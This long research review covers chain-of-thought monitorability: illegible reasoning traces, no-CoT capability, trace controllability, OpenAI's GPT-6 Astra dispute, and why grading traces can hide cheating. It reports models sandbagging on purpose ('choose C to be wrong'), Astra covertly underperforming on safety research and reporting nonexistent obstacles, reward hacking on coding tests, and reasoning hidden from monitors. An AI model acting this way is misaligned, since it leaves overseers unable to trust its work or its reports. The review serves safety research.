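To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words when it answered Chinese questions. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, though part of the drop could have come from the restriction itself disrupting the model. But on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the same restriction improved accuracy, perhaps because most questions of that kind in the model's training data were in Chinese. So switching helps on some problems and hurts on others, and the model isn't very good at switching only when it helps. When a small predictor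 guided it towards useful switches, accuracy rose by 2.92 percentage points.

The language switches that help reasoning most may be less readable than others. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that more accurate switching was associated with better performance on reasoning tasks, and more fluent switching with worse performance.

Language mixing is a mild form of illegibility compared with text that makes no sense in any language, because a reader who knows both languages, or a monitor model trained on both, can still follow most of the trace.

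### The study of 14 models

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, looked for that more serious kind in 14 models. GPT-4o graded the traces, giving higher scores to less legible ones. R1 answered 100 GPQA science questions three times each, with the multiple-choice options removed to make the questions harder.

R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters in their reasoning traces, then gave a coherent final answer. Claude models' traces were much more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible traces. Traces also became less legible as questions got harder, which would make monitoring harder on the tasks where people most want to see the reasoning. When Jose cut traces off at a legibility threshold and had the model answer from only the remaining text,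 accuracy fell by 53%.

The R1 results depended heavily on which company ran the model. R1's weights are public, so many companies offer it, and Jose's requests had gone to one called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran the same code using another company, Novita.

| | Targon (original test) | Novita (repeat) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
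| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

(The remaining answers were partly correct.) Novita's version was also more accurate, which suggests that Targon's copy of R1 was faulty. On the questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more, 78% of its answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's.

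Jose found this convincing and agreed that bad set-ups had contaminated his results and that the paper didn't properly support some of its claims. He also mentioned feedback that the grader had inflated some scores for reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. He still thought the QwQ results were probably less sensitive to the choice of company, though he wasn't confident. The findings about difficulty and truncation are also in doubt to the extent that they rely on the same R1 traces.

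*What counts as illegible reasoning?* likewise describes trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using a language model to detect it. This is partly because legibility depends on the reader. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) note in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that other models increasingly read traces to monitor them or learn from them. A small, cheap monitor may not be able to follow a trace that GPT-4o can.

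### Odd words in o3's traces

The evidence is harder to dismiss for o3, because OpenAI both made and hosts the model. 1a3orn quotes several extracts from a paper about training models not to scheme (pursue hidden goals). In one, o3 reasons about deliberately doing badly on a task and trying to "appear plausible to watchers". The word "watchers" is unusual here, but a reader can work out that it probably means people who might be checking o3's work.

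Other extracts are much worse. One runs "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions", then repeats a few of those words more than ten times. In another, the model gets stuck on "disclaim", "escalate" and "vantage", writes "Ok I'm going insane", decides to step back, and returns to a fairly clear discussion of what to answer.

o3 doesn't seem to use these words to hide anything. According to figures that 1a3orn cites, "marinade" appeared 8,344 times as often in o3's traces on ordinary science puzzles as in human text, and 6,943 times as often in tests of the model's alignment. If o3 used the word to conceal its intentions, we would expect it to be more common in the alignment tests, where o3 had something to conceal.

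Readers have seen some of the same vocabulary in GPT-5's traces, including "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow". On the podcast episode *RL's a Hell of a Drug* (The Cognitive Revolution), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also discusses "vantage", "illusions" and "watchers" as a model's internal shorthand. Apollo found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, up from 0.016% for GPT-5 but still only about one token in 180. One commenter, however, has argued that newer models such as GPT-5.1 write more like people.

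The published extracts aren't a random sample, because people quote the strangest ones. It is also hard to tell what they show about outcome-only training, since OpenAI doesn't publish enough about how it trained these models. Claude's traces read much more like ordinary English, but one participant in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic's training has clearly put pressure on them. If so, they can't show what a model would write without such pressure.

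### When training makes traces easier to monitor

RLVR can also have the opposite effect. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from R1, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. They trained on four kinds of data (mathematics, code, science and instruction following), separately and in combination. In instruction following, a program checks whether the response obeys a stated requirement, such as a word limit.

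They measured monitorability mainly with hints, as the faithfulness studies did. The score was again the product of two shares, but without the square root. For example, a monitor that flags 70% of hint-influenced responses and clears 80% of the others would score 0.56. The table shows average gains across the two models on science, code and general questions.

| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
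| --- | --- | --- |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column somewhat overstates the models' early performance, because it uses the best score from the first 300 steps. Even so, most of the improvement clearly came early. Instruction-following data helped even when it came last. After 600 steps on the other three kinds of data, another 600 on instruction following raised Qwen3-4B's best score from 0.54 to 0.64.

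In several settings, monitorability did not improve as a by-product of training. Training Qwen3-4B only on science made its traces slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less so on code. On mathematics data, the smaller model's average monitorability score was 0.39 after training on easy problems but only 0.21 after training on hard ones. Raising the response limit during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered its average from 0.36 to 0.29, although accuracy improved slightly. Higher accuracy didn't reliably go with higher monitorability in either model.

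Xiong and colleagues think the gains come mainly from the models becoming less random and settling on fewer ways to respond. That would explain why hard problems help so little, since a model that rarely succeeds has few successful responses to settle on. It also fits Meta's observation that gibberish became rarer at first and returned later.

Their other, less comforting explanation is that as monitorability rose, the models paid more attention to the prompt while reasoning and answering, but the answers tended to pay less attention to the reasoning. A trace might therefore mention a hint more often without having more influence on the answer, which Xiong and colleagues warn could create a false sense of monitorability. To check, they changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and looked at whether the final answer changed with it. This measure rose and fell with the hint scores on most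 tasks for Qwen3-4B, but less consistently for the smaller model.

This study didn't measure readability, so it doesn't contradict the reports of illegible traces. A trace has to mention the hint to score well, but it can be garbled. Both models had already learned from long reasoning traces before the experiment, which ran for only 800 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. The results are good evidence that outcome rewards don't immediately make a trace worse, but they are limited evidence about very long training.

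### Does the strange text do any work?

A monitor can skip strange text that is only a by-product, but it misses part of the reasoning if the model is using that text to reason.

The SPAR researchers produced nonsense that looks like a pure by-product. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K at a high temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, and added a reward for variety. One question asked how many weeks Carrie has to babysit, at $80 a week, to buy an $800 phone if she gets $240 for her old one. The trace contained Korean and Thai characters and bits of computer code. In between, the model wrote the correct steps in plain English, subtracting 240 from 800 to get 560, then dividing by 80 to get 7.

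The researchers also tried reversing the usual penalty, so that the model was rewarded for moving away from its reference copy. It typically solved the problem legibly and then added hundreds of meaningless symbols. But the models were small and the problems were easy. A commenter expected that with longer training a model would start to make some use of the gibberish because it was there.

1a3orn lists several explanations for strange text and the evidence that would support each:

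| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
| --- | --- |
| A more efficient language | Removing the text hurts accuracy a lot, and word frequencies follow the same pattern as in human languages |
| An accidental habit | Removing it makes little or no difference |
| A way to break out of repetitive reasoning | It comes in long blocks, removing it hurts somewhat, and models with tools do it less |
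| Random drift | Penalising it costs nothing |
| Learned habits that conflict | It appears mostly on unusual questions and doesn't increase much during training |

On this view, the performance lost to DeepSeek's language reward is weak evidence that mixing languages helps reasoning a little, as is the drop when Li and colleagues blocked English. The evidence that nonsense text helps is weaker. Jose's 53% drop in accuracy may not mean that the illegible parts matter, because cutting them also shortens the trace and leaves the model to continue from text unlike anything it would normally write. Either change could reduce accuracy even if the missing text was meaningless. Length does matter. When another researcher gave QwQ complete traces to answer from, less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length.

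The SPAR researchers describe a better test, which Fabien Roger suggested to them. It involves training one copy of the base model on the original traces and another on the same traces with the gibberish deleted, then comparing their accuracy. Each copy would have been trained on the kind of trace it writes, so a difference in accuracy would be much better evidence that the gibberish helps.

Jose compared legible and illegible traces on the same question, using 100 traces for each of 100 questions. He found very little overall relationship between legibility and correctness, although on many individual questions one kind was correct more often. He points out that illegible text could help a model and still be less useful than clear reasoning. Even then, the worry for monitoring is that the model can use text the monitor can't understand.

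We have only a hint of the answer for o3. One user put "marinade", "disclaim" and similar words into a prompt, and o3 did the task without commenting on them. When the user replaced them with other random words, o3 commented on them, and they visibly affected its output. This suggests that o3 had learned to ignore its own odd vocabulary, at least in a prompt. Outside researchers can't run Roger's test on o3, because OpenAI doesn't release its raw traces.

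## Do newer models still need to write their reasoning down?

METR's case for reading traces, even unfaithful ones, applies only to tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons a trace might reveal what a model is doing. The model may need to write its reasoning down to do the task, or it may tend to write it down even when it doesn't need to. The tendency can disappear when developers change the training, so the need is more reassuring. But whether a model needs to write depends on how it is built, and in 2026 researchers found that newer models could do much more without writing than older ones.

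### Why long calculations need written steps

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer below with information from earlier tokens and sends the result up. The model picks a token at the top of the stack, and it needs one pass through the stack for each token it writes.

This limits any calculation in which each step depends on the one before. If a layer can do one such step, a model with L layers can do about L steps in a pass. To go further, the model has to get a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom. In an ordinary transformer, the only way to do this is to write a token, which the next pass reads. If the model writes n tokens before a one-token answer, then:

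> sequential steps ≈ L × (n + 1)

Suppose a model has 80 layers and a task needs 800 steps in a row. At one step per layer, that takes ten passes, so the model has to write at least nine tokens before it answers. In practice it would need more, because with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token can carry less than 18 bits back to the first layer, about enough for a five-digit number.

The argument fits the earlier experiments in which rows of dots failed to replace a reasoning trace. Dots give the model extra passes, but because every dot is the same, the model can't use them to feed an intermediate result back into its first layer.

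A task may require less writing than it seems to, though, because a layer can do many things at once and some methods shorten a chain of steps. In the puzzle that Ran-Milo and colleagues studied, the model has to follow links such as 3→7→1→5. Following them one at a time takes a step per link, but one layer could work out where two links lead from every number at once. The next layer could join those results to cover four links, and the one after that eight, so ten layers would be enough for 1,024 links. The limit of L steps therefore applies only to steps that no such method can combine, and it is hard to say how many of those a real task contains. A model may also need fewer steps because it has memorised the answer.

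People also might not be able to read the nine tokens. The argument implies only that some information must pass through the text, which could be as strange as parts of o3's traces.

### Looping the layers

A design called recurrent depth weakens the necessity argument directly. The model sends its intermediate result through the same layers several times before it picks a token. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, describes this as looping an interim output back through the transformer. If the model goes through the layers r times for each token, the formula becomes:

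> sequential steps ≈ L × r × (n + 1)

| Layers | Times through the layers per token | Tokens written before the answer | Sequential steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| 80 | 1 | 9 | 800 |
| 80 | 10 | 0 | 800 |
| 80 | 10 | 9 | 8,000 |

Going through the layers ten times allows as many steps as writing nine tokens. But between loops, the model passes on a long list of numbers instead of a word, so a monitor has nothing to read. The method is probably attractive because a loop takes about as much computing as a pass that writes a token, but can carry far more information forward.

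Looping shortens the trace a model needs to write but doesn't eliminate it. A task with 80,000 sequential steps would still need at least 99 written tokens with ten loops, compared with 999 without looping. A reader of the shorter trace has to guess more of what happened between one token and the next.

Experts whom the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) interviewed for its report *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) disagreed about whether architectures that reason without text would become dominant.

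### The reassuring results of 2025

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published the most thorough measurements of monitorability so far in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor to predict properties of other models' behaviour. They scored its predictions with g-mean², the share of real cases flagged multiplied by the share of other cases cleared, which Xiong and colleagues also used.

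A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how common the property is, which matters when comparing models that misbehave at different rates. A monitor that is right 99% of the time, both on cases with the property and on cases without it, always scores 0.98. F1, a more common measure, combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases that the monitor flags. On F1, the same monitor would score 0.99 if half the cases had the property, but only about 0.66 if one in a hundred did.

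One test gave models a cybersecurity question and warned them that they would not be deployed if they turned out to know the subject well. Some models then answered wrongly on purpose. One trace included the words "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." The researchers also ran the question without the warning to measure how much the warning changed the answers. In both cases they told the monitor that the model had received the warning, so the monitor had to look for evidence in what the model wrote.

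In another experiment, the coding task was impossible, so the model must have cheated if its program passed the tests. The experiment measured whether the monitor could detect the cheating.

A monitor that saw only the trace did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the largest scale then available.

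Guan and colleagues also found that a developer could often replace a model that writes little with a smaller one that writes more, performs as well and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power. They call this extra computation a monitorability tax. The result is what we would expect from the necessity argument, because a less capable model has to do more of its work in writing. When traces were short, however, monitorability was generally quite low.

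Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and the code for the score in April 2026 (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), so other groups can now repeat much of this work.

### Can a model change its trace on request?

Even a model that needs a trace might be able to leave out the revealing parts. CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks published in March 2026, tests a simple version of this ability. Researchers from OpenAI and three universities gave models a problem and an instruction about how to write the trace. For example, a model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. The CoT controllability score is the share of traces in which the model follows the instruction.

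Models were very bad at following instructions about what to write in their reasoning traces. In one case reported by The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR". It used the word, wrote in its trace that it had done so, and then used it four more times. Models followed similar instructions far more often in their final answers, between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time.

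Controllability scores were typically low, but press accounts differ on the highest. The Decoder gives 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and says that most models stayed below 10%. Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, gives a maximum of about 15.4%. Both articles give 0.1% as the lowest score, but they report different numbers of tasks, so they may describe different versions of the paper.

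RLVR lowered controllability by more than a factor of ten during training. This makes sense if the reward depends only on the answer, because following an instruction about the trace earns no reward and may reduce accuracy. Harder tasks and longer traces also lowered the score. Larger open-weight models scored higher than smaller ones, an early sign that the ability might grow. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the score by up to four percentage points.

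OpenAI saw the low scores as a reason for confidence in monitoring but warned that future models might learn to reshape their reasoning. It began reporting controllability for new models with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which followed instructions about its reasoning in only 0.3% of traces 10,000 characters long.

### How much can a model do without a trace?

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured no-CoT capability, which is how well a model performs without writing a reasoning trace. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related subjects. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to prevent the models from writing any reasoning before answering.

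They expressed the results as a time horizon, the typical time that people need for a task that the model gets right half the time. To find it, they fitted a curve to the model's success rate:

> chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(b × (ln t − ln h)))

Here t is the human time, h is the horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of one-minute questions and 20% of nine-minute questions. The curve then passes through 50% at three minutes, because three minutes is three times one minute and a third of nine.

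They found a horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5 as well. The horizon had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a wide 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. On a second scale, GPT-5.5 could answer questions without a trace that the older reasoning model o3-mini needed at least about 1,500 tokens of reasoning to answer. Measured human times were available for only some of the questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of the rest. The trend stayed roughly the same when the researchers used only measured times.

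For comparison, METR found that the horizon for software tasks done with written reasoning doubled every 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement since then came from reasoning in text. That is good evidence that the necessity argument still held for the models they tested, at least on long tasks.

They suggest that three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to obey an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. It probably isn't enough for a complex long-term plan. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

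### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, gave controllability scores for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports them:

| Model | Traces that obeyed the instruction |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

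GPT-5.4's score of 0.3% doesn't belong in this series, because 10,000 characters is probably around 2,500 tokens and longer traces are harder to control. The three models in the table had traces of similar length, so length can't explain the increase. The low scores lasted about six months, though March's results had made it reasonable to expect them to last longer.

OpenAI also reported that Astra misbehaved less. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes models as becoming harder to monitor even as they may be getting safer. But when models are harder to monitor, it is also harder to establish that they are safer. If some of the warnings depend on reading the trace, fewer warnings could mean that Astra misbehaved less or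 that its traces revealed less.

A later finding shows how a trace can miss something important. OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra sometimes did poor work on safety research, for example by abandoning solutions that worked or reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities work. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that Astra met about 10% of the hidden requirements on the safety versions and 16% on the capabilities versions. In most of the affected sessions the researchers first noticed, the trace contained no obvious decision to do badly.

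That doesn't establish that Astra was hiding a plan. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that its underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model treated the tasks as suspicious without openly refusing them. But Ward and colleagues thought a model could make short decisions without writing anything down, and whether to put full effort into a task is that kind of decision.

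### The dispute over Astra's design

The argument about Astra's traces began within days of its release. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports safety researchers' claim that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Astra's critics included Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned. Both had co-written the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, as had OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which they asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

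Much of the dispute concerns recurrent depth. Mint's *Caution* says that Astra "reportedly" uses it, and Galetti is similarly cautious. But Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* states as fact that OpenAI recently changed its models' architecture so that they can think longer before each token of the trace.

OpenAI has confirmed part of this, saying that its ability to monitor Astra had decreased from the previous model. According to Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*, a Romanian article based on Axios's reporting, OpenAI also accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but says this was not intentional. OpenAI disputes a report by The Information that a new technique for improving performance may have made the model's reasoning less transparent. Pachocki told journalists that monitoring AI models' reasoning would become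 harder over time. A few days after the release, he called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026).

Whether OpenAI intended the change makes little difference to monitoring, but its cause determines what developers could do about it. If looping is responsible, they could make the model loop less and accept lower efficiency. If the change comes from models getting better at predicting text, there is no single design choice to reverse.

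Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, reviewed the next Astra model in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He argued that OpenAI seemed to have no plan to fix the problem and that its trace monitoring had lost its value where it mattered most, or soon would. But he accepted that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they saw both the trace and the actions.

### OpenAI's explanation

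In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which OpenAI published on 10 November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues studied what makes models harder to monitor. They used no-CoT capability and CoT controllability as proxies for monitorability, and found that some architectural changes and lower perplexity in the base model improve no-CoT reasoning.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, researchers record the probability p that the model gave it, and then calculate:

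> perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the four tokens of a passage, its perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2.8 tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Better prediction probably helps a model reason without a trace because human writing leaves out steps. A textbook may go straight from "3x + 7 = 43" to "x = 12". To give "12" a high probability, the model has to subtract 7 and divide by 3 before it writes anything. Part of each reduction in perplexity probably comes from getting better at filling gaps like this. If so, ordinary training on text directly rewards reasoning without a trace, and a model needs to write down less of its reasoning as it improves, even if its layers never loop.

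The study partly supports both sides of the dispute. It supports the critics' concern that architecture can make written reasoning less necessary, though its summary refers only to "some architectural changes" and doesn't name recurrent depth. But it also suggests that models would eventually stop needing written reasoning even without such changes. Pachocki and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

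The findings on controllability are harder to fit with earlier work. Pachocki and colleagues report that reinforcement learning and data written by other models can raise it, whereas CoT-Control had found that RLVR lowered it sharply. Both could be right, because training on mathematics answers does not reward a model for following instructions about its trace, while a developer's full training covers many other tasks, some of which may reward following instructions more broadly. Text from older reasoning models may also teach a new model to treat its trace as a style of writing it can vary. These explanations are guesses, but it is safe to conclude that reinforcement learning does not always affect controllability in the same way.

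Neither result strictly contradicts Guan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning caused no material loss in how well a monitor did. They didn't measure how well a model could control its trace, and they tested an earlier generation of models.

### UK AISI's report

UK AISI published its own measurements on 2 December 2026. Its blog post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

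*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Astra could solve mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Under the same restriction, the best earlier model could solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

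An increase from 6 minutes to 40 is about 2.7 doublings. At the rate Ward and colleagues measured, that would take nearly three years, and even at the fastest rate in their range it would take more than a year. The comparison is rough, because UK AISI used only mathematics problems while Ward and colleagues used a mixture of subjects. Still, a jump this large between successive models looks more like a break in the trend than a continuation. A change in architecture would explain a break better than a gradual fall in perplexity would, but another possible explanation is that Astra had unusually good training in mathematics.

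UK AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces, but still had trouble doing so when the trace ran to tens of thousands of words. OpenAI and UK AISI both report that newer models are better at avoiding monitors in some tests.

The tests are becoming less natural. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model that often raises this possibility in tests may write differently in ordinary use, in ways that are hard to predict.

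Findings also conflict on how much a trace helps the monitor. Guan and colleagues found that it helped a great deal, but in UK AISI's simulation with two Astra models, adding the full trace made the monitor miss more violations. UK AISI has suggested that models from the same family may share blind spots, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A monitor from another developer might have done better, so the result doesn't show that traces have stopped being useful in general.

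UK AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. But it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

### Why the two proxies can mislead

Researchers would rather measure monitorability directly, but that requires enough examples of the behaviour they want to catch, and Guan and colleagues point out that a model that rarely misbehaves produces few. No-CoT capability and controllability are easier to measure in any model, so they are useful for following a trend, but they can give the wrong impression of a particular model.

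No-CoT capability measures what a model could do without a trace, but not whether it writes one when free to do so. Ward and colleagues note that some models write out reasoning they don't need. A model with a 40-minute no-CoT horizon might therefore still be easy to monitor because it tends to write out its reasoning anyway, at least until further training changes that tendency.

The measurement can also be too low. Reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately, so the unfamiliar restriction may make them perform worse than they could. They might also be able to encode some reasoning in innocent-looking text, which a test with no trace would not detect. Results from mathematics also may not carry over to the planning that a monitor is meant to detect. A competition problem is self-contained, whereas a plan to sabotage a project depends on what other people do, so a model may have to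 keep revising it.

Controllability has a different weakness. A model can pass the test by avoiding the word "chromosome" while still explaining exactly how the genes are arranged, so a monitor would lose almost nothing. The score also comes from models given an explicit instruction, and UK AISI's report has no figures for how often models leave things out of their traces in ordinary use.

OpenAI's November study found that a model's control over its reasoning trace can be only weakly connected to whether it gets past monitors. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control were no more successful at doing so. A low control score doesn't guarantee that monitoring will work either, because a model that is bad at following instructions about its trace could still write almost nothing, leaving a monitor too little to read.

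The two measures are more informative together. A model with high controllability but little no-CoT capability could leave a necessary calculation out of its trace, but it would then probably get the answer wrong. A model with the opposite profile could do the task without writing out its reasoning, but might mention the important part anyway. A model that scores highly on both is the greatest concern, because it could omit a piece of reasoning from the trace and still use it. By the end of 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest published scores on both measures among the models compared here, although its no-CoT score of 40 minutes came from mathematics and its controllability score of 60.9% came from traces of only about a thousand tokens.

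## Why do some researchers want the trace left out of the reward?

Developers may not be able to stop new models from doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, but they do choose what training rewards. Many safety researchers want them to leave the trace out of the reward. Training changes whatever the grader reads, so a model whose trace is graded may learn to write what the grader rewards, and the trace is then worse evidence of what the model is doing. Leaving the trace out does have a drawback. Traces are often unsound and sometimes omit the real reason for an answer, and a grader that read them could penalise both faults.

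### What a trace is evidence of

The best-known statement of this position is a July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which has more than 40 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, UK AISI and elsewhere. They contrast an ordinary chat model's step-by-step reasoning with the trace of a reasoning model trained only on outcomes. The chat model's steps are part of its output, which its developer has trained to look helpful and harmless, so they will tend to look harmless whether or not the model is. In outcome-only training, a plan in the trace to cheat on a test doesn't lower the model's reward as long as the answer scores well. The trace may therefore contain things that graders would penalise in an answer.

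The case for leaving the trace ungraded then goes like this:

1. A trace is evidence about a model partly because nothing rewards the model for making it look good.
2. If a grader rewards good-looking traces, the model can score better by behaving better or by no longer writing about its bad behaviour.
3. It is often easier to learn to stop writing about it.
4. Training then removes the evidence in the cases where the model is still misbehaving, which are the ones a monitor is there to catch.

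Leaving the trace ungraded removes only one cause of misleading traces, so an ungraded trace can still be misleading. Such training neither penalises nor rewards admissions in the trace, and in the hint studies, models trained with outcome rewards often used a hint without mentioning it.

Researchers already use traces to catch more than cheating. According to Korbak and colleagues, traces have often shown when a model was only pretending to have goals people would approve of, which could give an early warning even if it has done nothing harmful yet. Traces also help developers notice faulty tests, for instance when a model has memorised the answers or fails because of a bug in the surrounding software.

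### Removing the cheating, or only the mention of it

The arithmetic of group-relative advantages shows how a penalty can go wrong. Suppose a model is working on a coding problem that is too hard for it, but the tests have a flaw that lets a fake solution pass. It gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass. The developer then adds a monitor that reads the trace and subtracts 1 if it finds a plan to cheat. In this invented example, the model writes eight outputs:

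| What the model does | Outputs | Advantage without the penalty | Reward with the penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes an honest attempt and fails | 4 | −1 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Cheats and writes the plan in its trace | 3 | +1 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | +1 | 1 | +2.65 |

Without the penalty, training reinforces all four cheats. The penalty stops training from reinforcing the three open ones, as the developer wanted, but it also makes the silent cheat the only output with a positive advantage, and that advantage is much larger than before. After enough rounds like this, the model will probably cheat at least as often as at the start without showing it in its traces, so someone who read only the traces would conclude that the penalty had worked.

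The prospects are better if the model can sometimes solve the problem honestly. If one of the four honest attempts had succeeded, it and the silent cheat would each have had an advantage of about +1.73. Training would then reinforce both equally, and whichever the model produced more often would tend to become more common. On a problem near the limit of its ability, the model is likely to produce the cheat more often.

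This only works if the model can cheat without writing about it. If it had to write out the plan, the penalty would either reduce the cheating or push the model towards wording that the monitor doesn't recognise. But many cheats on coding tests need little planning, such as the fake Fibonacci function that is right only for the tested inputs.

A grader can avoid the problem without using the trace if it detects the fake solution by reading the program. A model that cheats without mentioning it in the trace then loses the reward too.

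### OpenAI's experiment

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it when a monitor found a plan to cheat in its trace. The penalty reduced stated plans to cheat more than it reduced cheating. The model kept exploiting the tests, often with nothing in its trace that revealed this to the monitor.

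This experiment, which Korbak and colleagues cite repeatedly, is the main evidence for their warning about grading traces. In some later experiments, models also learned to hide their reasoning, but in others the traces stayed informative even though training rewarded concealment. Some rewards on the trace therefore don't make it uninformative, and researchers needed a way to predict which ones will.

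### When the two rewards conflict

In 2026, Google DeepMind's safety researchers published a framework for making that prediction before training starts. They divide the reward into two parts:

> total reward = output reward + CoT reward

The output reward depends only on the final output, such as whether a program passes its tests, and the CoT reward depends only on the text of the trace. The CoT reward changes which words the model writes, while the output reward changes the computation that produces the answer. A developer can ask whether a trace could get a high CoT reward and still truthfully describe the computation that gets a high output reward.

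| How the rewards relate | Example of a CoT reward | Could a high-scoring trace describe the real computation? | Predicted effect on monitorability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They conflict | A penalty for writing about cheating, when cheating passes the tests | No | It falls |
| They are independent | A reward for writing only in capital letters | Yes, because the model can announce in capitals that it is about to cheat | None |
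| They agree | A reward for valid steps, when valid steps lead to the right answer | Yes, and writing such a trace helps the model get the answer | It improves |

The researchers tested the framework on two tasks. In one, the model had to follow a sequence of coin flips and report the coin's final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. The conflicting reward penalized length, which forced the model to abbreviate so heavily that a reader could no longer be sure what the abbreviations meant. In the other task, the model put a backdoor (a hidden way in) into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor.

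On both tasks, monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under independent or agreeing ones. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to raise through training, because the model kept its habit of writing out what it was doing. In some of the experiments where models never learned to hide anything, the pressure to hide may have been too weak or too brief to overcome that habit.

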